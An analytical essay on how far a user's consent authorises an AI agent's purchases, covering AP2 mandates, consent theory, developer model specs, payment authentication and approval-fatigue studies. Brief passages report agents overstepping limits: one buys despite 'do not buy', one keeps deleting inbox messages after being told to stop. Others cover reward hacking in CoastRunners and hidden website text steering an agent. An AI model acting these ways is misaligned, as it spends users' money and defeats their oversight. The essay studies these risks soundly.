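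The credential provider is the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. Wherever the table has the user signing, the company that provides the agent may sign instead, after obtaining her consent. With the user present, she approves the finished basket, which is close to the view that each purchase needs its own approval. If she is absent, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent writes out what it thinks she wants as a set of limits. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by conventional code, shows them to her, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
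2. The trusted surface produces the signed open mandates. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent shops alone. When it has chosen, the merchant signs the basket, including the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the basket against its own part of the limits and takes the payment. The merchant and its payment processor send back signed receipts.

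A hash, a short code computed from the basket, links the two closed mandates. Any change to the basket changes the code, so nobody can reuse Ana's signed payment for different goods. The agent may present the same open mandates for a second basket only if it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. If the merchant cannot tell whether a basket satisfies a limit, it can return an error, and the user may then have to decide.

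Each party sees only what it needs. A bank acting as credential provider can verify the payee, the amount and the payment date, but it doesn't need to see the basket. The merchant can verify that the user's limits allow the items and the seller. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with a related shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. In a dispute, an investigator can match the two mandates through the hash.

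AP2's standard limits could not express everything in Ana's grant. She could set a maximum of £600 and an expiry date. But AP2 restricts payees by naming particular merchants, with no category for "any airline", and its date limit applies to the day of payment rather than the day of travel. The current specification does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. Developers can define new limits, including one on arrival time, if they also specify how to evaluate them. An airline whose software did not recognise a new limit would have to treat it as failed, so adding one might prevent Ana from booking with that airline.

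Once the signatures check out, the records are good evidence of what the user approved and what each party saw, but weaker evidence of what she wanted. According to the specification, the limits let a merchant or bank verify that a purchase matches the user's intent, but the merchant or bank can verify only that it matches the limits she approved. The specification leaves open how the agent works out those limits from her request. If the agent's provider signed on her behalf, the signature proves only that the provider vouched for her consent.

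In Ana's case, the records would show that she approved £600 of travel and that the assistant spent £560 of it. The airline could use them as evidence if she denied giving permission, and she could use them if the assistant had spent £620. AP2 leaves it to others to set the rules for deciding disputes, and therefore who bears the loss.

Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, the technical body that manages card payment specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS reports that the framework would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer had authorised.

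### From a goal to an enforceable limit

The main objection to this view is that the limits a machine checks can leave out part of the user's goal. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 "but do not buy it". The agent buys one anyway. The user approved its access to the shop weeks earlier, so its token is valid, and the shop never receives the instruction not to buy.

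Here the user did state the limit, but only the company that ran the agent had it. Luitel proposes that the company turn the request into structured limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, show them to the user for approval, and send a signed version to the shop and the payment service. AP2 does something similar when the agent repeats a request back to the user. Luitel's proposal would very likely have prevented the purchase of the shirt.

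A limit that the user never stated is harder to recover, especially when nobody can predict which actions the task will need. Zhou and Zhang survey several responses:

- Some systems derive limits from the task. Conseca draws them from context that someone has marked as trustworthy, and DRIFT works out the steps it expects and the values each may use, which it can revise as the task proceeds.
- MiniScope waits for the agent to propose a plan and then selects permissions that cover it.
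- Progent checks each action against a policy and requires approval before anyone expands the policy.
- Other systems predict the user's preferences from context, or apply her standing rules and consult her when the rules do not settle the matter.

Many of these methods use a language model to write the limits, which seems to bring back the unreliable interpreter the view was meant to exclude. The risk is smaller if the model writes the limits before it visits any websites, because it has seen less material that an attacker could have planted. Ana can also read the limits, and once she has approved them, conventional code can enforce them and attenuation stops later delegates from exceeding them.

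Her approval is a weaker safeguard against omissions, because people can check what is on a list more easily than they can notice what is missing. She would have recognised what she wanted if the assistant had looked up the programme and proposed "arrive by 9 a.m. on 12 May". But if it had shown her only the destination, the dates and the £600 cap, she would probably have approved that too, since every line was correct.

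The AP2 documentation makes the more modest claim that enforced limits bound the damage even if an agent chooses badly. That is true of Ana's trip, which could not have cost her more than £600. The limit gives her good grounds for calling a £620 purchase unauthorised, but it is a poor reason for saying that she authorised every purchase within it. Similarly, a daily limit on cash withdrawals doesn't imply that a bank's customer wants to withdraw that much every day.

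## The view that authorisation follows what the user meant

On the fourth view, what Ana meant determines which purchases she authorised, so a £600 cap does not show that she authorised every purchase below it. Her words and settings are evidence of what she permitted, often very good evidence, but they may allow things she did not permit. The late flight could therefore be unauthorised even though it passed every recorded check.

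People usually interpret one another's permissions by what the speaker meant. A host who tells a guest to help himself to anything in the kitchen is not offering him the rent money she keeps there in a biscuit tin, and she doesn't need to say so. Even the most literal reading of Ana's request depends on an assumption about which Lisbon she meant, since there is also one in Ohio.

### What consent is and how far it extends

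Philosophers discuss such permissions as forms of consent. Consent makes it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong another person, such as entering her house or spending her money. Philosophers disagree about what consent is, and *Permissive consent* (2016) describes three positions: that it is a mental act, that it is a mental act plus behaviour that signifies it, and that it is a performative, an act like promising or commanding.

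In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue that consent is just an attitude. They agree that a promise doesn't exist until the other person hears of it, but think consent can exist without being communicated. If Ana is happy for her neighbour to pick apples from her tree, he has her consent even if she has never told him. This account gives her full control over her permissions, because nobody can gain a right to her apples or money by misreading her.

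But other people may be unable to find out what Ana has permitted. Suppose she refuses to board propeller planes and has never told anyone. If her attitude alone sets the limits, a ticket on a propeller plane is unauthorised, and the assistant could not have prevented the mistake, however careful it was. In other cases, the user has no relevant attitude. Ana had not thought about non-refundable fares when she typed her request.

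Other philosophers hold that consent requires communication. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person who gives valid consent must understand that she is giving it, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to allow. The last condition requires her and the recipient to share an understanding of what will change between them. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, also emphasises shared understanding, and questions the usual focus on consent as a protection for autonomy. If Ana took her request to mean arriving in time for the opening, but the assistant's plan allowed any arrival that day, they had no shared understanding that covered the late flight. It is unclear, though, whether a program can share an understanding with anyone.

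The philosopher Tom Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defends a third account. He had earlier argued that consent needs both an attitude and its communication, the position that Alexander and colleagues attacked. In the book he holds that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else may act. He starts from the fact that people use consent to justify themselves to the person who gave it. A guest accused of taking the rent money could not defend himself by quoting the host's words, because he had good reason to know what she meant. Dougherty concludes that the scope of consent depends on certain evidence about how to interpret it, including evidence that the recipient ought to have looked for.

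On this account, as on the agency view, Ana's permission does not cover the late flight if the assistant could have found one within her budget that arrived in time. It would cover a ticket on a propeller plane, because nothing she had said or done revealed her objection to flying on one.

Dougherty's account also has the odd consequence that a permission's scope can change when the person who gave it has done nothing. Suppose the organisers post the programme at one o'clock. The late flight might fall within Ana's permission at noon and outside it an hour later. That is tolerable for a delegated purchase, since the assistant can only use the evidence available when it buys. The account suits software better than its rivals do, because it does not require the assistant to have a mind or direct access to Ana's thoughts.

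### Why an instruction leaves gaps

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) explains that on Bratman's account a plan has a hierarchical structure that a person can fill in later as required. Ana had decided to attend the conference. How to travel, which flight to take and which fare to accept were smaller decisions within that plan, to be made later, so her silence about refunds was not careless.

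People normally fill the gaps in their own plans by looking for means that serve the purpose and don't clash with their other plans. If Ana had to be at her sister's wedding on the morning of 15 May, she would not choose a return flight that landed that afternoon, though she might not think to mention the wedding to an assistant. Gabriel notes that an AI system working at speed could face choices for which a person's explicit intentions give incomplete guidance.

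This limits what the fourth view can settle. Ana's purpose counts against a late arrival, because someone who travels to a conference normally wants to be there when it starts. It is a much weaker guide on refunds. She had left that decision for later, so there may be facts about what she would have decided but none about what she meant.

### Six things an assistant could follow

An assistant that fills the gaps in a user's instructions needs a standard for doing so. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six goals for an AI system that serves one person. It could follow her instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or her values.

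Suppose the assistant finds five return journeys that fit Ana's dates and budget, and the conference opens at 10 a.m. on 12 May. Each standard gives a different result once we add some further facts about her.

| What the assistant follows | What it takes into account | What it books |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The city, the dates and the £600 ceiling | Any of the five |
| Expressed intentions | She is going for the conference | The £590 flight, which lands at 8 a.m. on 12 May |
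| Revealed preferences | She has never taken a flight that leaves before 9 a.m. | The £560 flight, which lands after the opening |
| Informed preferences | The opening speaker has cancelled, which Ana does not know, and nothing else that day interests her | The £430 flight, which lands on the evening of 12 May |
| Interests | She is recovering from flu and needs a night's rest before the conference | The £600 flight, which lands on the evening of 11 May |
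| Values | She thinks people should not fly if they can go by train | The £595 train journey, which arrives on 11 May |

Gabriel finds difficulties with every row. Following instructions alone can end as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel also mentions a program that researchers trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

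Following expressed intentions avoids that kind of literalism, but those intentions can be irrational, harmful or misinformed. Ana's is misinformed, because she wants to arrive in time for a speaker who will not be there. A system may also need to understand a lot about her preferences and the customs around her before it can work out her intention.

Revealed preferences have the advantage that the assistant can observe them. But different preferences can explain the same behaviour. Ana may dislike early mornings, or her employer may have booked all her previous flights. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to unfamiliar situations, such as Ana's first conference abroad. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that a person may click a link without benefiting from it or expressing her real values. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may learn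 to want less.

To follow informed preferences, the assistant has to correct the preferences it observes, and it may get this wrong. Following interests avoids some of the harm that following preferences can cause, but Gabriel points out that something can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it. Following values raises the problem of who chooses them. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these goals, so that people can direct a system within limits that protect them and others.

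But he was asking what AI systems should aim at, which is a different question from what a user has permitted. Only the first two rows of the table depend mainly on what Ana told the assistant. The other four depend on facts about her that would be true even if she had never asked for a trip. Those facts give the assistant good reasons to tell her things, such as that the speaker has cancelled, but they don't make it acceptable to book a flight that misses the whole first day and let her find out why at the airport.

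### How OpenAI and Anthropic tell models to read a request

AI developers have had to choose among these standards in practice. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent among the Model Spec's five values. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

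The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's new rules for interpreting requests. The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and consider other evidence of what the user wants. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading if it can. It should check with the user if it expects she might not endorse her request on reflection, or if it finds a new opportunity she might want.

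The £590 flight in the table fits both readings of Ana's request, since it costs less than £600 and arrives in time. The assistant could probably book it without asking. If the only flight that arrived in time cost £620, the assistant should check with her first, as a sensible human delegate would.

The revised Spec also has a subsection on how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand the user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the model should not overgeneralise from this history or let it override the details of a request. Ana's habit of avoiding early flights would therefore be a weak reason to make her miss the opening.

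The previous version gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant was supposed to consider which of its actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI has also distanced itself from Gabriel's last option. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society.

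*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026; lead authors Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith) is the equivalent document for the Claude models. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so one word would be too literal an answer. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content.

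Under the constitution, Claude should consider the user's deeper goals and unstated standards as well as her immediate request. In one example, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude notices others. It should point them out, because she presumably wants the whole program to work, but it does not have to fix them. In another, Claude disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed. It can raise concerns, but should then try to fix it her way. In both cases, Claude can use its understanding of her goals to inform her, while she keeps control of the task.

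Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity" and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. They also count asking needless questions during simple tasks as a fault. It is unclear which instruction applies to the non-refundable fare. If the user has to approve every such detail, delegating the booking saves her little effort, but a wrong guess could lose her £560. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

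These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revision, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Even if a model followed the rules perfectly, that would show only that it had interpreted the request as its developer wished, and Ana could still dispute that she had permitted the result.

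### Wanting the result and predicting a yes

Ana wants to be in Lisbon by 10 a.m. on 12 May. An assistant with access to her email might find the password to her employer's travel account and charge a £620 flight to it. She would get the outcome she wanted, but she never permitted the assistant to use the account and might lose her job over it. People often want something only if they can get it in an acceptable way, so Ana's wanting the result is weak evidence that she permitted how the assistant achieved it.

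A supporter of the fourth view can answer that the user also intended not to steal from her employer, and that this is part of what she meant. The answer works for that case, but it makes the view depend on a very detailed account of what is in her mind. The more of that account the assistant fills in for itself, the more it predicts what she would say instead of interpreting what she has said.

According to a passage of the Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the user's. A model can help a user reflect, for example before she sends an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she may eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

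Suppose the assistant has read five years of Ana's messages, and it is right 95% of the time when it predicts that she would agree to a purchase. If it makes 100 purchases on that basis, she would have refused about five of them, and it cannot tell in advance which five. If it asked her before each purchase, she could refuse those five.

She also loses the chance to set conditions or change her mind in the other 95 cases. If the assistant had asked about the £620 flight, she could have agreed on condition that it found a cheaper hotel, or refused for the first time because she had decided that morning to start saving money. The power to give or refuse permission is useful to her partly because it lets her depart from her past choices. If the company behind the assistant earns a commission on more expensive flights, she has a further reason not to let its software act on a prediction of her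 answer.

Alexander and colleagues think consent is only an attitude, but they do not have to accept the prediction. A prediction that Ana would agree if asked is about an attitude she would form on hearing the question. When the assistant found the £620 flight, she did not know it existed, so she had no attitude towards it. On their account, good evidence that she already accepts something is different. If she wrote to a friend yesterday that she would happily pay £620 to be there on time, the message is evidence of an attitude she already has.

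Predicted consent matters when the person can't be asked. A doctor treating an unconscious patient, for example, has reason to consider what the patient would have wanted. Ana's case is different because she can be reached by phone, and if she doesn't answer, at worst she misses a seat.

### Letting inferred intent narrow a permission but not widen it

None of this justifies literal obedience, which can fail the user just as badly. An assistant that ignored Ana's purpose could book her on the two-day coach, and she could not point to any instruction it had broken. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, models that follow instructions only literally fail to use their abilities in the cases their users did not foresee, where those abilities are most needed.

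Under one proposal, the assistant may use what Ana probably meant as a reason to reject a purchase that her words allow, but not as a reason to make one that her words forbid. It should therefore pass over the late £560 flight when the £590 flight is available, and it may not buy the £620 flight without asking. Muruaga's system applies a similar restriction formally by rejecting any declared purpose that goes beyond the user's permission.

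The case for this rule is that the two kinds of mistake usually have different consequences. If the assistant wrongly concludes that Ana would dislike a flight, she may miss a good fare, but she keeps her money and can correct the assistant. If it wrongly concludes that she would pay more than £600, it spends the money before she knows.

Wrongly narrowing an authorisation is not always less harmful than wrongly widening it. If the assistant rejects the last seat to Lisbon because it is mistaken about Ana's tastes, she may miss the conference. An attacker can also exploit a rule that only allows narrowing. Hidden text on a hotel's website might lead the assistant to conclude that Ana objects to every other hotel in the city. The assistant would then book the attacker's hotel without exceeding any of her limits.

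Another problem is deciding how far Ana's permission extends before anyone narrows it. She never told the assistant that it could give the airline her passport number, but it may be unable to book an international flight without doing so. Her initial permission therefore has to include what her request ordinarily implies, and working that out already requires some judgement about what she meant. The rule is much easier to apply to a number or a name, because seeing that £620 is more than £600 doesn't require interpreting her intentions.

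As a theory of consent, the proposal is too strict. On Dougherty's account, the evidence can support a reading broader than the words. If Ana tells a friend to take an apple from a bowl of apples and pears, and he knows that she only wants the fruit eaten before it spoils, he may take a pear. Similarly, the message to her friend about happily paying £620 might show that she had stopped caring about the ceiling. The better argument for the one-way rule is practical. Software can misread such evidence, outsiders can fake it, and Ana can usually raise the ceiling herself in a few seconds if the assistant asks.

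## The view that each consequential act needs its own approval

On the fifth view, the assistant should have shown Ana the late flight before paying for it, instead of guessing whether she would accept it. A person consents to a transaction only when she can see its terms. Ana's request therefore allowed the assistant to search and propose a booking, but not to spend her money.

The main argument for this view is that people often do not know what they will accept until they see the options. When Ana typed her request, she had no opinion on whether saving £30 was worth missing the opening session, because she did not know she would have to choose. If the assistant had shown her both the £560 and £590 flights, she could have decided in a moment, and nobody would have had to work out what "for the conference" implied about arrival times.

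European rules on online contracts already require something similar. According to Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, the buyer must get information before the contract, a chance to review and correct the order, and a step to confirm it. Rida describes four levels of delegation to AI agents. At the lowest, the agent may fill a basket but needs the user's approval to complete anything, while at the highest it compares, books and pays across several services.

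The view is too strict as a complete theory of consent. Ana validly agreed to let her gas supplier collect bills she had not seen, and a diner who orders the chef's choice has agreed to pay for it. The view is more plausible if it covers only consequential acts, but then somebody has to decide which acts those are. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses four categories that ordinary users can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. If the assistant decided which acts were consequential, it could avoid asking for approval by classing a purchase as minor.

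Approval also protects Ana only from the assistant's mistakes, not her own. Mrs Philipp saw the payee and the amount and confirmed both of her transfers, but the fraudster still got the money.

### Strong customer authentication

European payment law requires specific approval for many electronic payments. Strong customer authentication uses at least two independent elements from three categories: something the payer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out that many of these checks depend on a human being present, since software cannot provide a fingerprint.

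The two elements show who approved a payment. For remote payments, such as online purchases, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also requires dynamic linking, which connects the approval to a particular transaction. The payer must know the amount and the payee. Her approval produces a code specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. The rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) contains the same requirement.

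Suppose Ana approves a payment of £560 to an airline, and something changes before the payment goes through.

| Change after Ana's approval | Is the code still valid? |
|---|---|
| The fare rises to £575 | No |
| The fare falls to £545 | No |
| A different airline takes the payment | No |
| The same airline puts her on a later flight at the same fare | Yes |
| The same airline replaces a refundable ticket with a non-refundable one at the same fare | Yes |

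The last two changes matter more to Ana than a £15 difference in price, but the code does not detect them. She might have a claim against the airline for selling her something else, but her bank would see a properly approved payment. AP2 goes further because its hash covers the whole basket.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) has explained that the code must be specific to the payee the payer agreed to, but that the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee. One option is the payee's account number. If Ana pays a travel agency, the agency is the payee, so it could even move her to another airline without invalidating the code.

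One approval can cover several payments. The EBA notes that the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Ana could approve a £400 flight and a £160 hotel together if her bank offered this, but the assistant would have to choose both first.

Solicitors Journal describes ways to let an agent pay without a fresh check each time. The customer could authenticate herself once, when she sets up the agent, and the agent could then use a token based on that check. This arrangement complies only if it meets the requirements "in substance as well as form". Even then, the customer would give her approval before anyone knows the price or the seller, which the fifth view was meant to prevent.

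### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI applied this view to shopping on 13 November 2026, when it launched a payment service for its AI agents. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is initially available to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers through OpenAI's agents, called dots.

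Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how an agent makes a purchase with a card the user has already added. When the agent is ready to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and the agent and the shop see only this token. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

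The Wallet would probably have given Ana a chance to notice the late flight, but only if the approval screen showed the arrival time. A line reading "return flight to Lisbon, £560" would be accurate but would not help her. Her card's existing protections would not help much either. They cover eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and leave the shop responsible for delivery and returns, but the airline would have supplied the flight she approved.

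Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI asks users about every purchase for now, but expects them eventually to delegate purchases within set limits, such as a spending cap, a category or a time period. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa likewise expects consumers to approve most agent purchases at first.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that the approval step should be removed, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button". This understates the Wallet's usefulness. Searching hundreds of flights takes much longer than approving one, so Ana would keep most of the benefit of delegating a trip. She would lose more if the assistant bought her groceries every week, or had to buy concert tickets the moment they went on sale while she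 was asleep.

### Whether people read what they approve

The other objection to constant approval is that people stop reading the prompts. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found this on Android phones in 2012, when Android showed users a list of an app's permissions before they installed it. They surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

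The largest recent experiment concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask users to approve commands before it runs them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

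Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline suggests fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, since more than four-fifths of testers missed the command even early on. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was making the automated reviewer the default.

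Its data on real use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most prompts probably concern safe commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People may read a plan more carefully because it describes the work in terms they understand, or they may simply disagree with plans more often. If the first explanation is right, that is encouraging for Ana, since an itinerary is more like a plan than a computer command.

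Users also cannot judge many of the prompts they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

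Yan's experiment gives the fifth view more support. In it, 113 people without a professional background in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing for each of Yan's four categories whether the agent could always act, had to ask first, or could never act.

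People who approved every action blocked more of the unrequested actions than people with standing rules, by about 20 percentage points. The 35 people with standing rules let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%), so those who approved every action must still have let through roughly 40%.

Unexpectedly, most of the standing rules' failures were actions that participants approved themselves. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they still approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions, and the other 15 went through automatically. Seeing fewer prompts evidently did not make these participants careful enough with the ones they did see.

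Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants faced very different tasks, so the gap between 13.6% and roughly 60% does not measure the effect of any one feature. Yan's prompts were fewer and concerned everyday actions, and both differences plausibly helped. One clear question about a £560 ticket for the Lisbon trip is more likely to get Ana's attention than the fortieth question of the day.

### Asking only about some purchases

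Several compromises would reserve approval for the purchases where it matters most. One is to require it only above a certain sum. If Ana sets the threshold at £50, her assistant can reorder coffee without interrupting her but must ask about the flight. It could also make ten £49 purchases without asking, so the rule needs a running total. EU payment rules similarly let banks skip strong customer authentication for remote payments of up to €30, but only until the payer has spent €100 or made five such payments since the last check.

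A price threshold treats a refundable £560 booking and a non-refundable one alike. Wagman suggests that a user should be able to add a condition such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". This follows the idea that irreversible acts need tighter control, which Tomašev and colleagues apply to delegation generally. The condition would have made Ana's assistant stop before paying. It would also have made the assistant stop for almost any cheap flight, but one question per trip is a minor inconvenience compared with a £560 mistake.

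Another compromise is to ask for approval only when the payee is new. European rules let customers list trusted payees and later pay them without a further check. This suits Ana's payments to her coffee supplier and guards against a fraudster who tricks the assistant into paying an unfamiliar account. It does little to stop the assistant from making bad choices. If Ana had put the airline on her list, the assistant could have bought the late flight without asking her.

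For an expensive trip, it works better to combine the conditions, so that the software asks for approval if the total is high, the purchase is irreversible or the payee is new. The request should also show the terms that a buyer would ordinarily check. Otherwise, Ana might approve a prompt about a non-refundable fare because she has no objection to the fare, and never notice the arrival time.

### Withdrawing consent during a task

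Permission to pursue a goal can last for hours, and Ana may change her mind before the assistant finishes. Suppose the assistant has asked one agent to book her flight and another to find a hotel, and the hotel agent has passed the search to a third service. Ana then learns that the conference has moved online and types "stop".

Ana's cancellation has to take effect at every service that can still act. The assistant must obey it, and it may not. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. The assistant must also know which services received the task, and each service must either receive the cancellation or check that Ana's permission is still valid before it acts. A service that accepts an access token without checking with the issuer may keep accepting it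 until it expires.

There may be no company that can see the whole chain. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts that considered this problem. They argue that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. With AI agents, the supervisor may see only the final result, another company may hold the logs, and the agent may act faster than a person can review its work.

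Refusing one step is also different from cancelling the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests, and the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. If Ana rejects a £590 flight, she probably wants the assistant to look for another, but she may want it to stop looking because the conference has moved online. A "no" button does not tell the assistant which she wants.

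Withdrawing authorisation also does not undo what has already happened. Under PSD2, a payer generally cannot revoke a payment order once her bank has received it. If the flight agent has already bought the ticket, Ana needs a refund, which she may not get if the fare is non-refundable.

Separate approvals make it easier to withdraw permission for a payment. If the hotel agent cannot get a payment token until Ana approves the booking, she can prevent the purchase by doing nothing, even if her "stop" message never reaches the agent. Separate approvals do not help with steps that needed no approval. The agent may already have sent Ana's name and passport number to several hotels, and she would have to ask each of them to delete the information.

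## Whose state of mind counts, and at what moment

The fifth view requires Ana to approve a flight just before the assistant pays for it, so her decision and the purchase happen together. The other four views allow a gap between a person's last decision and the act, and they deal with it differently. The tool view requires only that Ana chose to use the assistant. Under agency law, the delegate's reasonable beliefs when acting matter. Under an explicit grant, only the limits Ana approved matter until she withdraws them, even if her plans change. Under the fourth view, the answer depends on what she meant, judged on the evidence available at the time of purchase.

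In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed about this gap. Two companies' programs had traded with each other overnight at about 250 times the market price. As far as the judges knew, nobody had asked a court before to apply the law of mistake to contracts made by algorithms.

### A failed price feed and a fallback price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, continually offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program placed these orders using prices collected from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter to match. The program lost its price feed and stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. Staff received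 no warning because the alert was switched off. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran out.

B2C2 traded on the exchange using software designed almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen. The software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange and could not run without such orders, so Boonen added a fallback price, known as a deep price. For sales of ether, he first set it very high, then cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10. In April 2017, one ether cost about 0.04 bitcoin.

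By 19 April so few orders were left that the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. B2C2's software had by then fallen back on its deep price, and in 13 trades it sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the earlier market price, that ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. One of the customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange's software did not check the balance.

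Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's contract that made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine had posted on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this notice was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

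### What the other side has to know

Under the law of unilateral mistake, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. A buyer who notices that a jeweller has typed £50 instead of £5,000, and accepts, cannot enforce the sale. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing about it. If the other party should have known about the mistake but did not, Singapore's courts can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

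Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik pointed out that a party who learns of a contract only after it is made cannot have known of a mistake when making it. Applied literally, a rule requiring that knowledge would let anyone who traded by algorithm keep the profits of other people's errors.

### The majority looks to the programmer

Four of the five judges ruled against Quoine on the contract claim. They began with how the contracts were formed. As in the English case about insurance software, the parties had accepted in advance whatever terms the programs produced. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal and to ask what they would have known. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen a method that gave them no chance to review the terms before the deal was made.

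Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and they did only what someone had programmed them to do. The majority therefore traced the output back to the programmer and looked at what he knew. The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the appeal judges extended this period until the contract was formed. Without that extension, a programmer who discovered Quoine's fault on 18 April and left his software running to profit from it would have escaped the rule.

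Low and Mik had also objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority answered that he need only have foreseen the type of mistake. It said the court should ask whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this.

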